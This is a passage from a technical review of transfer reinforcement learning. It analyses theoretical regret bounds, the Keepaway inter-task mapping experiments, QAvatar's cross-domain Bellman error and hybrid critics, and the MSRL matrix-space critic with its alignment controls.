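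Besides a shared $\phi$, the main similarity condition is that the target's $\mu(s')$ must be a weighted sum of the sources' $\mu(s')$, with weights that can differ for each $s'$. So if an action can lead to a certain state in the target, the same action from the same state must be able to lead there in at least one source. The agent must also be able to explore all the feature dimensions in each source. With enough source data, the bound on its regret in the target is then the bound it would have if it knew the true features, multiplied by a factor that reflects the size of the weights. This factor is large if states that are common in the target are rare in the sources.

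This guarantee requires generative access to the sources, meaning a simulator that the agent can set to any state and action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that ordinary interaction isn't enough under the same conditions. Suppose one source has red walls, another has blue walls, and the target has some of each. An agent that explores the two sources separately could give the label "1" to the left side of the red room and the right side of the blue one. Each set of labels works in its own room, but in the target the same label refers to two different places. With a simulator, the agent can put a red view into the blue room's dynamics and see where it leads, which links the two sets of labels. Ordinary interaction is enough if every view can occur in every source. The impossibility proof applies only to agents that rely entirely on the transferred features, so it doesn't rule out success for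 an agent that keeps training them in the target.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose the right action at 25 steps in a row. They used five sources and counted the episodes needed to solve the target:

| Features | Same observations in all sources | Different observations in each source |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| Learned with a resettable simulator | 7,790 | 7,764 |
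| Learned by ordinary interaction | 8,006 | Not solved |
| Learned from the best single source | Not solved | Not solved |
| No transfer | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Features learned from a single source weren't enough even when the observations were the same, because they can merge two positions that behave identically in that source but differently in the target. The learner without transfer used BRIEE, an algorithm that must discover the features itself, so the comparison isn't fully matched. BRIEE's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 148,000 episodes in the first setting. The episode counts exclude source training.

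Sam, Chen and Yu (2024), in *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, consider other kinds of shared structure. In a film recommender, for example, thousands of films, which are the actions, may behave like combinations of a few genres. The agent learns the genres from the source tasks, and a factor of $(dM)^3$ then replaces the number of films in the target's regret bound, where $M$ is the number of sources and $d$ is the number of genres in each. Ignoring episode length, this bound is better than the best possible without transfer only when there are more than $(dM)^3$ films. For three genres and two sources, that threshold is 216 films.

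They also define a coefficient $\alpha$ for how hard it is to build the target's features from those of the sources. For three of the four kinds of structure they study, the number of source samples their algorithms need grows with $\alpha^2$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this. For the fourth, it grows with $\alpha^4$. Their main analysis assumes that all the tasks have the same states and actions, but they note that the source and target need to share only one of the two, depending on the structure.

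## Experiments that map one environment's states and actions to another's

Most of the theory so far assumes that the source and target have the same states and actions. If a game gains a player or a robot gains a leg, the source Q-function has no input for the new readings and no output for the new actions. An inter-task mapping matches each target state and action to a counterpart in the source, so the agent can look up the counterpart's value. A person can write the mapping by hand, or the agent can learn it from target data. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their critic a matrix with the same layout in every environment.

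### A hand-written mapping for Keepaway

Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, moved Q-functions between versions of Keepaway, a simulated football game. In the source task, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a 25-by-25-metre field. The keeper with the ball receives 13 readings, such as the distances to other players and the angles of the passing lanes. It can hold the ball or pass to either the nearest or the second-nearest teammate. The reward is the number of time steps the ball stays in play. The target task adds one player to each side, which increases the readings to 19 and the actions to four.

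The mapping runs from the target to the source. Anything that exists in both games maps to itself, and anything that involves a new player maps to the nearest equivalent:

| Four against three (target) | Three against two (source) |
|---|---|
| Distance to second-nearest teammate | Distance to second-nearest teammate |
| Distance to third-nearest teammate | Distance to second-nearest teammate |
| Distance to third-nearest taker | Distance to second-nearest taker |
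| Hold the ball | Hold the ball |
| Pass to third-nearest teammate | Pass to second-nearest teammate |

In the main experiments, the Q-function divides the range of each reading into overlapping intervals and assigns a weight to each pair of interval and action. The value of an action is the sum of its weights for the current readings. Suppose the third-nearest teammate is 14 metres away. For a pass to that player, the target Q-function starts with the weight learned in the source task for a pass to the second-nearest teammate at 14 metres. Taylor and colleagues copy all the learned weights in this way and set the remaining weights to the average of the copied ones.

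The resulting values are wrong in at least two ways. Passing to the second-nearest teammate always has the same value at first as passing to the third-nearest, because both sets of weights come from the same source action. Each value is also a sum over 19 readings instead of 13, so if they all contribute equally, the values start about 46 percent higher than in the source. Even after 6,000 source episodes, the players initially kept the ball for only 9.2 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds without transfer.

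They did learn much faster, though. This table shows how many simulated hours they needed before they could keep the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds:

| Source episodes | Source training | Target training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 250 | 0.7 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| 3,000 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 18.8 |
| 6,000 | 21.7 | 8.6 | 30.2 |

Counting only target training time, 6,000 source episodes work best and cut training time by 72 percent. When source training time is included, 250 source episodes work best and cut the total by 43 percent, while 6,000 save almost no time.

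Part of the gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline. The players in the table chose a random action 1 percent of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5 percent in the target, players without transfer needed only 17.6 hours. Players with 1,000 source episodes needed 12.8 hours, or 15.6 including source training. Transfer therefore reduced total training time by 11 percent, compared with 36 percent at the 1 percent rate.

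### What made the Keepaway transfer work

With little source training, much of the benefit came from the average weight. After 100 source episodes, copying the learned weights alone reduced target training from 30.8 to 25.7 hours, and also filling the gaps with the average weight reduced it to 17.7 hours. After 3,000 source episodes, filling the gaps made little difference. Setting every weight to an arbitrary 0.5 slowed learning, and with every weight at 1, none of the ten runs reached the threshold within 45 hours. These results fit the hypothesis that copied values can help just by having the right average magnitude.

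Small mistakes in the mapping did limited harm. After 3,000 source episodes, target training took 9.1 hours with the correct mapping, 10.3 hours when the pass to the third-nearest teammate mapped to holding the ball, and 12 hours when everything new in the target started from the average weight.

The most similar source wasn't always the best. In one version of the target, the players passed inaccurately and needed 54.2 hours to learn from scratch. Starting from a source with equally inaccurate passing cut this to 29.9 hours, but a source with accurate passing cut it to 24.2. In a game of five keepers against four takers, 1,000 episodes of three against two helped more than 1,000 episodes of four against three. Taylor and colleagues suggest that players learn more from the same number of episodes when the source is easier. Measures that compare only the environments don't account for how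 good the source's learned values are.

The mapping covers states and actions but not rewards. When the source gave a reward of 1 per action instead of 1 per time step, 3,000 source episodes reduced target training only to 19.4 hours. When the source was Giveaway, which has the opposite goal and gives a reward of −1 per time step, target training took 32.9 hours, slightly longer than from scratch. Taylor and colleagues call this difference significant, but with 30 runs and standard deviations of 9.0 and 4.7 hours, it is only about 1.1 standard errors. This is weaker evidence of negative transfer than one might expect from tasks with opposite goals.

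Reversing the sign of the Q-values learned in Keepaway wouldn't give the best policy for Giveaway, the opposite game, because those values measure what happens under the Keepaway policy. Keepers in Keepaway learn to hold the ball until a taker is about six metres away and then pass. With the signs reversed, they would pass until a taker came close, which would keep the ball in play much longer than holding it and letting the takers win it.

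Taylor and colleagues also tried keeping the source Q-function fixed and adding a new one that learns in the target:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{src}}(\phi(s),\psi(a)) + Q_{\text{new}}(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ maps target states to source states and $\psi$ maps target actions to source actions. This reduced target training to 17.8 hours after 3,000 source episodes, so it was less effective than copying the weights. They attribute the difference to the lack of an averaging step. This method also always gives the source values full weight, however badly they fit the target.

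### QAvatar and the cross-domain Bellman error

QAvatar learns both the mapping and how much weight to give the source. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, measure how well the source critic fits the target with the cross-domain Bellman error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,a) = \Big|\,Q_{\text{src}}(\phi(s),\psi(a)) - r_{\text{tgt}}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{src}}(\phi(s'),\psi(a'))\big]\Big|.$$

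The next state $s'$ comes from the target's transitions, and the next action $a'$ from the agent's current policy. The error is zero everywhere if the mapped source values satisfy the target's Bellman equation for that policy. Chen and colleagues call a source critic $\delta$-Bellman-consistent if some mapping makes its average error at most $\delta$.

In the five-cell corridor with the goal moved from cell 5 to cell 1, an agent that always moves left receives a reward of 1 when it moves from cell 2, and the episode ends. The identity mapping, which maps every cell and action to itself, gives this move its source value of 0.66, so the error is 0.34. The mirror mapping, which swaps left with right and cell 2 with cell 4, gives a value of 1 and an error of zero. From cell 3, the errors are 0.14 with the identity mapping and zero with the mirror mapping.

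The error also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent moves left or right by coin toss, the mirror mapping has an error of 0.09 for moving left from cell 3, because the source values assume optimal behavior after that move. A perfect mapping can therefore have a substantial error early in training.

QAvatar learns the mappings $\phi$ and $\psi$ by minimising the squared error on target transitions while the source critic stays fixed. A separate normalizing flow keeps the mapped states and actions within the ranges possible in the source. Training doesn't require matching pairs of source and target runs.

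Earlier methods often learned mappings by matching movements and ignored the target's rewards. Chen and colleagues show the problem on a 3-by-3 grid with a treasure worth 0.5 and an exit worth 1. Two source paths to the exit are equally long, but only one passes the treasure. The target's best path also passes the treasure, but matching movements can't determine which source path corresponds to it. The Bellman loss distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the path with the treasure and 1 for the other.

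### The weight on the source critic

QAvatar also trains an ordinary critic on the target data. It combines the two critics into a hybrid critic,

$$f(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{tgt}}(s,a) + \alpha\,Q_{\text{src}}(\phi(s),\psi(a)),$$

and trains the policy to favor actions with a high $f$. The weight on the source critic is

$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}}{\epsilon_{\text{src}} + \epsilon_{\text{tgt}}},$$

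where $\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target critic's average Bellman error and $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$ is now the average cross-domain error. If the target error is 0.6 and the source error is 0.2, the source critic gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the source error is 1.8, its weight is 0.6/2.4 = 0.25.

The source weight can determine which action gets the higher value. Suppose the target critic gives two actions values of 1.0 and 1.4, while the mapped source critic gives them 2.0 and 1.0. With a source weight of 0.75, the hybrid values are 1.75 and 1.10, so the policy shifts toward the first action. With a weight of 0.25, they are 1.25 and 1.30, so it shifts toward the second.

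Target Transfer Q-Learning makes a similar comparison but switches completely to whichever function has the smaller error. Chen and colleagues' bound would also be lowest with a complete switch, but they use a gradual weight because the error estimates are noisy and frequent switching could make training unstable.

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee covers a version of QAvatar that stores its values in a table. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting distribution that includes every state and action. After $T$ rounds of training, the average loss compared with the best policy is at most

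$$\frac{\ln|A|+1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha_t\,\epsilon_{\text{src},t} + (1-\alpha_t)\,\epsilon_{\text{tgt},t}\Big], \qquad C = \frac{2c}{(1-\gamma)^3\mu_{\min}}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of target actions and $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely starting state and action. The number $c$ is at least 1 and is larger when the agent's policies rarely visit the states and actions that the best policy uses.

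The first term shrinks with training, but with 100 equally likely starting state-action pairs and a discount of 0.99, the constant $C$ is at least 200 million. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below 0.0000005. The bound supports reducing the errors, but it gives almost no information about how well the agent will perform.

The gradual weight also leaves room for some negative transfer. It makes the expression in square brackets equal to

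$$\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{src}}\,\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}}{\epsilon_{\text{src}}+\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}}.$$

With a target error of 0.6 and a source error of 1.8, this term is 0.9, which is worse than using the target critic alone. As the source error grows, the term approaches twice the target error but never exceeds it, because the source critic's weight shrinks only as fast as its error grows. Chen and colleagues incorrectly say that with a very poor source, the term reduces to the ordinary target error.

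They also estimate how many target samples the agent needs. Transfer lowers the estimate if the set of possible mappings is small compared with the set of possible Q-functions. However, they assume that for every policy the agent uses in training, some mapping reduces the source error to zero. The mapping may have to change with the policy, since even the perfect mirror mapping in the corridor had an error under a coin-toss policy.

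### Results across robot bodies

The main experiments use neural networks and soft actor-critic (SAC), so the guarantee doesn't cover them directly. In two simulated running tasks, the target robot has an extra leg, which gives HalfCheetah three legs and Ant five. In two manipulation tasks, the source is a Panda robot arm and the target is a UR5e arm. In the navigation task, the source robot is a car with two action dimensions and the target is a walking robot with twelve. These are the numbers of target steps needed to reach a fixed performance threshold, averaged over five runs:

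| Target task | QAvatar | SAC from scratch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 126,000 | 176,000 | 0.72 |
| Ant | 206,000 | 346,000 | 0.60 |
| Door opening | 48,000 | 98,000 | 0.49 |
| Table wiping | 72,000 | 98,000 | 0.73 |
| Navigation | 218,000 | 490,000 | 0.44 |

QAvatar was faster on every task, but these numbers exclude source training, which took a million steps for each running task and 500,000 for each of the others. In HalfCheetah, transfer saved 50,000 target steps, so the same source would have to serve 20 such targets to save as many steps as its training took. In navigation, two targets would be enough. The source steps matter less if the source is an easy-to-run simulator and the target is a physical robot, which is the use Chen and colleagues have in mind. QAvatar also takes about twice as long to compute as SAC.

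QAvatar and the baseline use the same SAC settings, but QAvatar also has a second critic and the mapping networks. Chen and colleagues don't test QAvatar with an untrained source critic, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from the source values.

They also tested direct fine-tuning, which copies the source networks and replaces the layers that no longer fit the target's inputs and outputs. The new layers start from random weights, and SAC then trains the whole network. This learned faster than training from scratch in the running tasks, but it learned slowly on the robot arms. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two arms represent states and actions. The average rewards at the end of training were:

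| Target task | From scratch | Fine-tuned | QAvatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,986 | 10,757 | 11,586 |
| Ant | 1,620 | 1,644 | 2,859 |
| Door opening | 95 | 130 | 217 |
| Table wiping | 48 | 42 | 77 |
| Navigation | 19.7 | 12.5 | 38.5 |

In the running tasks, fine-tuning had lost its early advantage by the end. On the robot arms, fine-tuning finished ahead of training from scratch at opening doors but behind it at wiping tables. Five runs are too few to settle these smaller differences. QAvatar's door-opening result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 131.

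PAR, another method that reuses source data, was designed for environments with the same states and actions. To apply it here, Chen and colleagues added zeros to the source data or cut off the last entries until the sizes matched. PAR finished below training from scratch on all five tasks. This may be because entries in the same position can still mean different things, but PAR also differs from QAvatar in other ways.

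*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe et al., 2026) reports that differences between bodies also caused problems when many robots shared one model. Grouping robots with similar bodies for the model's updates substantially reduced the conflicts between robots.

### Reversing the Ant's goal

The clearest test of the mapping uses the same robot body in both tasks. The source is the standard Ant task, which rewards a four-legged robot for moving forward. The target differs only in rewarding it for moving backward. Both versions of the experiment use the same source critic.

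With the identity mapping, the source critic gives high values to actions that move the robot forward, which is the wrong direction in the target. QAvatar gave the source critic a low weight in this version.

In the other version, QAvatar learned the mapping. The Ant's body is symmetrical from front to back, so a mirror mapping can treat its back as its front. An action that moves the robot backward in the target then corresponds to one that moves it forward in the source, and the source critic gives that action a high value. QAvatar gave the source critic a high weight, and the critic helped the robot learn.

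Whether a source critic is useful therefore depends on the mapping as well as on the critic and the two environments. The mirror mapping works because it preserves both the effects of the actions and the rewards. If one of the Ant's front legs were damaged, its body would no longer be symmetrical and the mapping would no longer be exact.

### Weak, unrelated and multiple sources

Chen and colleagues also gave QAvatar a poorly trained HalfCheetah critic, from a source agent with a return of about 1,000 instead of 7,000. The weight QAvatar gave this critic fell to a small value by the end of training. In another test, the source was Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and the target was table wiping with a robot arm. The tasks have no obvious common structure, but QAvatar showed no negative transfer. Two tests can't rule out harm in other cases, particularly since its gradual weighting never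 removes a poor source's influence completely.

QAvatar can also combine several sources by weighting each critic in inverse proportion to its error. If the target critic has an error of 0.6 and two source critics have errors of 0.2 and 0.6, the target critic gets a weight of 0.2 and the source critics get 0.6 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues trained one source Ant with its front legs disabled and another with its back legs disabled. Using both source critics helped a normal Ant more than using one.

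### When a low error is misleading

A useful critic can have a large cross-domain Bellman error. In the corridor with rewards ten times larger, the source $Q$ ranks every action correctly, but its value for entering the goal is 1, while the reward is 10. No mapping can fix this, because a mapping can only select from the source critic's values, and none of them exceeds 1. The critic would therefore get a low weight, even though an agent could act optimally by following it zero-shot.

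A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values either. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at a discount of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. When the value errors at a state and its successor are in the same direction, they partly cancel in the Bellman error, so QAvatar can favor the less accurate critic, as Target Transfer Q-Learning can.

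How QAvatar learns its mapping may also make the comparison between the two critics less fair. The mapping loss, as Chen and colleagues write it, lets training change both the current value and the next value to make them agree. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this kind of training on ordinary value functions, using a million transitions from the policy they were evaluating, and found that it produced the lowest Bellman errors but not the most accurate values. Standard SAC holds the next value fixed during each critic update, so the source critic's error could be lower partly because the mapping's training reduces that error more directly.

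The danger is greatest before the agent has seen an informative reward. Suppose all rewards are zero, and the mapping sends every target state and action to a single source pair with value $v$. The error is only $(1-\gamma)|v|$, or 0.01 for a value of 1 at a discount of 0.99. If that pair has value zero, the error is zero. The normalizing flow doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the mapped states realistic but doesn't require them to differ.

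Such a collapsed mapping gives all actions the same value, so it can't favor a wrong one, but it can slow learning by taking weight away from the target critic. A source weight of 0.95 shrinks the differences between the target critic's action values to a twentieth of their normal size. The problem can continue after the first reward. If one transition in 1,000 gives a reward of 1, a mapping that sends everything to value zero still has an average error of only 0.001.

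A mapping that hasn't collapsed can do more harm. Suppose the source and target are both the original corridor, with the goal in cell 5. The agent's policy is always to move left, and it has moved from cell 4 to cell 3 and then to cell 2. The correct identity mapping has errors of 0.15 and 0.14 on these two steps, because the source values were computed for an agent that would turn round. The mirror mapping has no error on either step, because it maps the agent's moves to moves toward the goal. QAvatar would then give the source critic a weight of 1 and favor moving left. The error appears only when the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 1, where the mirror mapping predicts a reward of 1 and the agent receives nothing.

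Fujimoto and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. If the data leave out transitions that affect later rewards, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining data. Chen and colleagues don't test whether QAvatar has this problem. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the reward depends on the robot's speed at every step, so the agent receives useful information from the start.

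Other methods that learn from rewards face a similar problem. If all rewards are zero, a bisimulation metric sets the distance between all states to zero. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* adds a reward for reaching states that a learned model predicts badly. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences in reward with differences in predicted reward, and proves that this can keep the average distance above zero in regions without rewards. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) also maps target states and actions into a source critic, and learns the mapping directly from target data to avoid degenerate solutions.

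QAvatar requires target data that include rewards as well as states, actions and next states, and that cover enough of the target environment to show where the mapping's predictions are wrong. It is therefore a form of source-augmented transfer, whereas an agent with a hand-written mapping can use the source values zero-shot.

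## Experiments that break the alignment on purpose

QAvatar learns to translate the target's states and actions into the source's. Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning (MSRL), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, instead gives the critic an input with the same layout in every environment. In a control, they gave the source and target different layouts, and the agent did worse in the target than it did with no pretraining.

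### Turning steps into a matrix

MSRL describes each step of an episode as a vector with five parts:

$$\psi_t = (x_t,\; x_{t+1}-x_t,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; 1).$$

The position $x_t$ consists of eight numbers, which can include velocities and the direction of the goal as well as coordinates. The displacement $x_{t+1}-x_t$ is the change in those eight numbers. The action $a_t$ has ten numbers, padded if an environment needs fewer. The normalised reward and the constant 1 bring the total to 28.

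The agent multiplies each number in the vector by every number in it, which gives a 28-by-28 table called the outer product. It then adds up the tables for all the steps so far:

$$M = \sum_t \psi_t \psi_t^\top.$$

This matrix stays the same size however long the episode lasts. It is symmetric, so it contains 406 distinct numbers.

In the five-cell corridor, each part of the vector needs only one number. Let the position be the cell number, and let the action be 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". An agent that walks from cell 3 to the goal in cell 5 takes two steps, with the vectors (3, 1, 1, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 1, 1, 1). The sum of their outer products is:

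| | Position | Displacement | Action | Reward | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Displacement | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The totals in the last column are a net movement of 2 cells, a reward of 1 and a length of 2 steps. The entry for position and reward is 4 because the agent was in cell 4 when it earned the reward. The entry for displacement and action is 2 because the agent moved in the commanded direction on both steps. If the action labels were swapped, the same walk would make this entry −2.

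A neural network called the value branch learns to predict value from this matrix. Each training example pairs the matrix at some point in an episode with the return from then on, or an estimate of it. For example, after the first step of the walk, the matrix contains only the products of (3, 1, 1, 0, 1), and the correct value is 1 because the agent is next to the goal.

The matrix is all zeros before the first step, wherever the agent starts, so the branch must give cells 1 and 4 the same starting value, although their true values are 0.729 and 1. The full critic can distinguish the two cells in the target because its input also includes the current observation.

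### What the matrix forgets

The matrix records the direction of each step, since walking from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a displacement of 1 and walking back gives −1. But it doesn't record the order of the steps, because a sum is the same in any order.

Suppose the goal gives a reward only if the agent visited cell 4 before it first visited cell 2. One agent starts in cell 3, goes to cell 2 and back, and then goes to cell 4 and back. Another starts in cell 3 and makes the same trips in the opposite order. Both end in cell 3 after the same four steps, so they have the same observation and the same matrix. But the first agent can no longer earn the reward, while the second agent's position has a value of 0.9.

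### The assumptions

Zhang and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- **Alignment.** All environments use the same measurements in the same order. The designer has to arrange this, and the researchers don't claim that arbitrary environments are aligned.
- **Sufficiency.** Two histories with the same current observation and the same matrix have the same optimal action-values. They also give the same probabilities for the next reward and observation after each action. The corridor where the order of visits matters breaks this assumption. If the observation already contains the full state, the assumption holds automatically, because the history adds nothing.
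- **Smoothness.** Small changes in the matrix cause nearly proportional changes in value.

Let $\Delta(H)$ be the change in an action's value when the matrix changes from $M$ to $M + H$. The smoothness assumption implies that for small changes,

$$\Delta(H_0 + H_1) \approx \Delta(H_0) + \Delta(H_1).$$

This rule motivates combining pieces of experience by adding their matrices. However, the error is guaranteed to become negligible only as the changes shrink toward zero, and the changes in real steps aren't that small. The constant alone adds 1 to one entry of the matrix at every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a rationale for the method, not as an exact law.

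The theory also uses a longer vector than the experiments do. It replaces the position with the midpoint of each step and adds the products of the action with the midpoint and the displacement. With the same eight position numbers and ten action numbers, this vector would have 178 entries instead of 28. The shorter vector can record how far the agent moved in total under each action, but not how each action's effect varied with position.

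None of the theorems limits how much the value of a given matrix can differ between environments. If an agent in the corridor moves from cell 3 to cell 4, its matrix is the same whether the goal is in cell 5 or cell 1, but its position is worth 1 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Measuring position relative to the goal would distinguish the two cases, because the step would start at −2 in the first and +2 in the second. Several of the targets in the experiments include goal-relative coordinates, but the case for transfer still rests on the experimental results rather than the theorems.

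### The transfer experiment

The four source environments are simple:

- GraphMotif, a set of directed graphs with paths, branches and cycles;
- MicroGrid, a set of small mazes, some with blocked passages or a key and a door;
- PointRooms, where a point moves through rooms;
- Dubins-Reacher, a low-dimensional control task where movement depends on the agent's heading.

Zhang and colleagues trained one value branch on data from all four sources for 100,000 updates. On held-out source data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the target values, so the branch had learned the source task well.

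The five target families are much more complex. They are a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze), a robot arm that reaches for or pushes objects (Reacher/Pusher), and three simulated bodies that must balance or move (Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid). Only the weights of the value branch carry over from the sources, and the whole system then trains on the target.

The researchers call this a "source-augmented target-training protocol, not a zero-shot control protocol". The copied branch couldn't control the target robot by itself because it doesn't take an action as a separate input, so it can't compare candidate actions in the current situation.

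MSRL also plans ahead using a library of up to 5,000 individual steps. For each action, the agent finds stored steps that began with that action in a compatible situation. It adds each step's matrix to the current one and uses the critic to estimate the value of the result. A learned filter removes combinations that seem impossible in the environment. The library improves performance even without pretraining. Removing it lowered the average score from 0.65 to 0.58, and removing only the filter lowered it to 0.60.

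The main measure is AUC over the first 500,000 of two million target steps, normalised within each target family and averaged over five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues show learning curves for all two million steps but no table of final performance. An early advantage may not last, as in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), where a pretrained robot critic started ahead of one trained from scratch but soon fell behind it.

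### Results of the controls

| Start of the value branch | AntMaze | Reacher/Pusher | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| From scratch | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Random branch | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Pretraining on observations only | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
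| Shuffled source values | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Misaligned input | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Pretraining improved the score by 0.08 or 0.09 in every family, which is about three standard errors if the runs were independent. Zhang and colleagues don't report standard deviations for the controls.

The random branch has the same architecture as the pretrained one but random weights, to test whether the gain comes from what the pretrained branch learned in the sources. A branch trained from scratch also starts with random weights, so the two set-ups appear to be the same, and their scores are almost equal.

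The **observations-only pretraining** experiment tests whether any pretrained value network would have helped. It trains a value network without the matrix branch on the source observations, then copies it to the target. The score fell 0.03 below training from scratch, but this learner also lacked the matrix branch in the target, so the drop could come from the missing branch rather than from harmful source values.

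The **shuffled source values** control, described earlier, pairs each matrix with the wrong value to rule out extra training as the cause of the gain.

**Misaligned input** keeps the correct values but arranges the numbers in the source matrix differently from those in the target matrix. Correct source values improved the score by 0.08 when the layouts matched and lowered it by 0.07 when they didn't. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that alignment matters.

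### Why bad pretraining can be worse than none

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the shuffled and misaligned branches did worse than training from scratch. The misaligned branch probably did worse because its errors are systematic. Suppose the relation between reward and displacement in the corridor is reversed in the source layout. When an agent in the target walks from cell 4 to cell 2, the branch converts its net displacement of −2 into a total reward of −2. The critic then undervalues positions on the left, and the actor learns to avoid them. QAvatar's weight on the source critic fell when that critic fitted badly, as in the reversed-goal test, but MSRL has no equivalent weight, so training has to correct the branch's errors.

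Shuffled values have no relationship to the matrices, so a network can only learn their average or memorise individual examples. Research on image classifiers suggests that memorising can either help or harm later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with random labels and then on new images. In some set-ups the networks learned the new images faster than networks trained from scratch, because their first layers had adapted to common patterns in the images. In others they learned more slowly, because their later layers had become too specialised and many of their units had stopped responding. Changing only the scale of the initial weights and the number of random labels could turn a benefit into a harm. MSRL copies the whole branch, including the later layers.

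Training can also make a network less adaptable even when the data are correct. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it generalised worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. In reinforcement learning, the values a network must predict keep changing as the policy improves, and *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that fitting one set of targets after another can reduce a network's ability to fit new ones. This loss of adaptability can't fully explain the results of the MSRL controls, because the correctly pretrained branch was also trained earlier and still beat the branch trained from scratch. But it may have made that branch's gain smaller and the controls' losses larger.

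The amount of source training may also matter. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports Atari experiments in which agents that trained on the source game for 200 million steps showed only neutral or negative transfer, while some agents that switched games after 10 million steps benefited. The paper suggests loss of plasticity as the cause.

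One way to test this explanation is to measure each branch's plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measures plasticity by giving a network new targets close to its current predictions and calculating what share of the error it can remove in a fixed number of updates. If the shuffled and misaligned branches scored as well as a fresh branch on this test, wrong values would be the more likely cause of their poor results. The effect of noise is hard to predict, since the paper's experiments show that adding it to an agent's observations and actions could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones.

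### Gains from pretraining other methods

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained eight other methods on the same source data. For two of them, TD-MPC and DreamerV3, they report a version trained from scratch as well. Both methods learn a model of the environment's dynamics along with the values.

| Method | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRL | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| TD-MPC | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
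| DreamerV3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

MSRL's advantage in overall performance is therefore larger than its advantage in transfer. TD-MPC gained more from pretraining than MSRL in AntMaze (0.11 versus 0.09), but TD-MPC gained only 0.02 in Humanoid, and DreamerV3 gained nothing in Walker2d. These results suggest that the source data can be useful without the matrix, at least to methods that also transfer a dynamics model.

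The other six pretrained methods scored between 0.53 and 0.60. Successor features, whose guarantee assumes that the dynamics stay the same, came last. The best of the six was a transformer that reads the steps in order and so keeps the order information that the matrix loses. Comparing it with MSRL doesn't show that order is unimportant, because MSRL also has its library of steps. A pretrained branch without the library would be a fairer comparison, but Zhang and colleagues report results without the library only for training from scratch.

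### Limits of the evidence

The researchers say the misalignment control mismatches "coordinate alignment, padding, or channel order", but they don't specify which of these they changed, or by how much. The result therefore shows that a consistent layout matters, but not whether positions, actions or rewards matter most. One separate test could swap only the action labels, and another could reverse the sign of the reward.

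Even in the aligned condition, actions don't have the same meaning in every environment. The action numbers encode a discrete move in the source mazes and joint commands in Hopper, and they have little in common beyond their slots in the matrix. Pretraining still helped, so the gain probably came mainly from positions, displacements and rewards, or from general features of the matrix such as the number of steps so far.

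Two of the tests Zhang and colleagues describe could have narrowed this down, but they report results for neither. One removes the entries that link reward to the other measurements. The other freezes the copied branch during target training, which would show how much the branch has to change. Freezing the body of a copied critic was very harmful in Wołczyk and colleagues' robot tasks, but that result may not apply to a branch that is only part of the critic.

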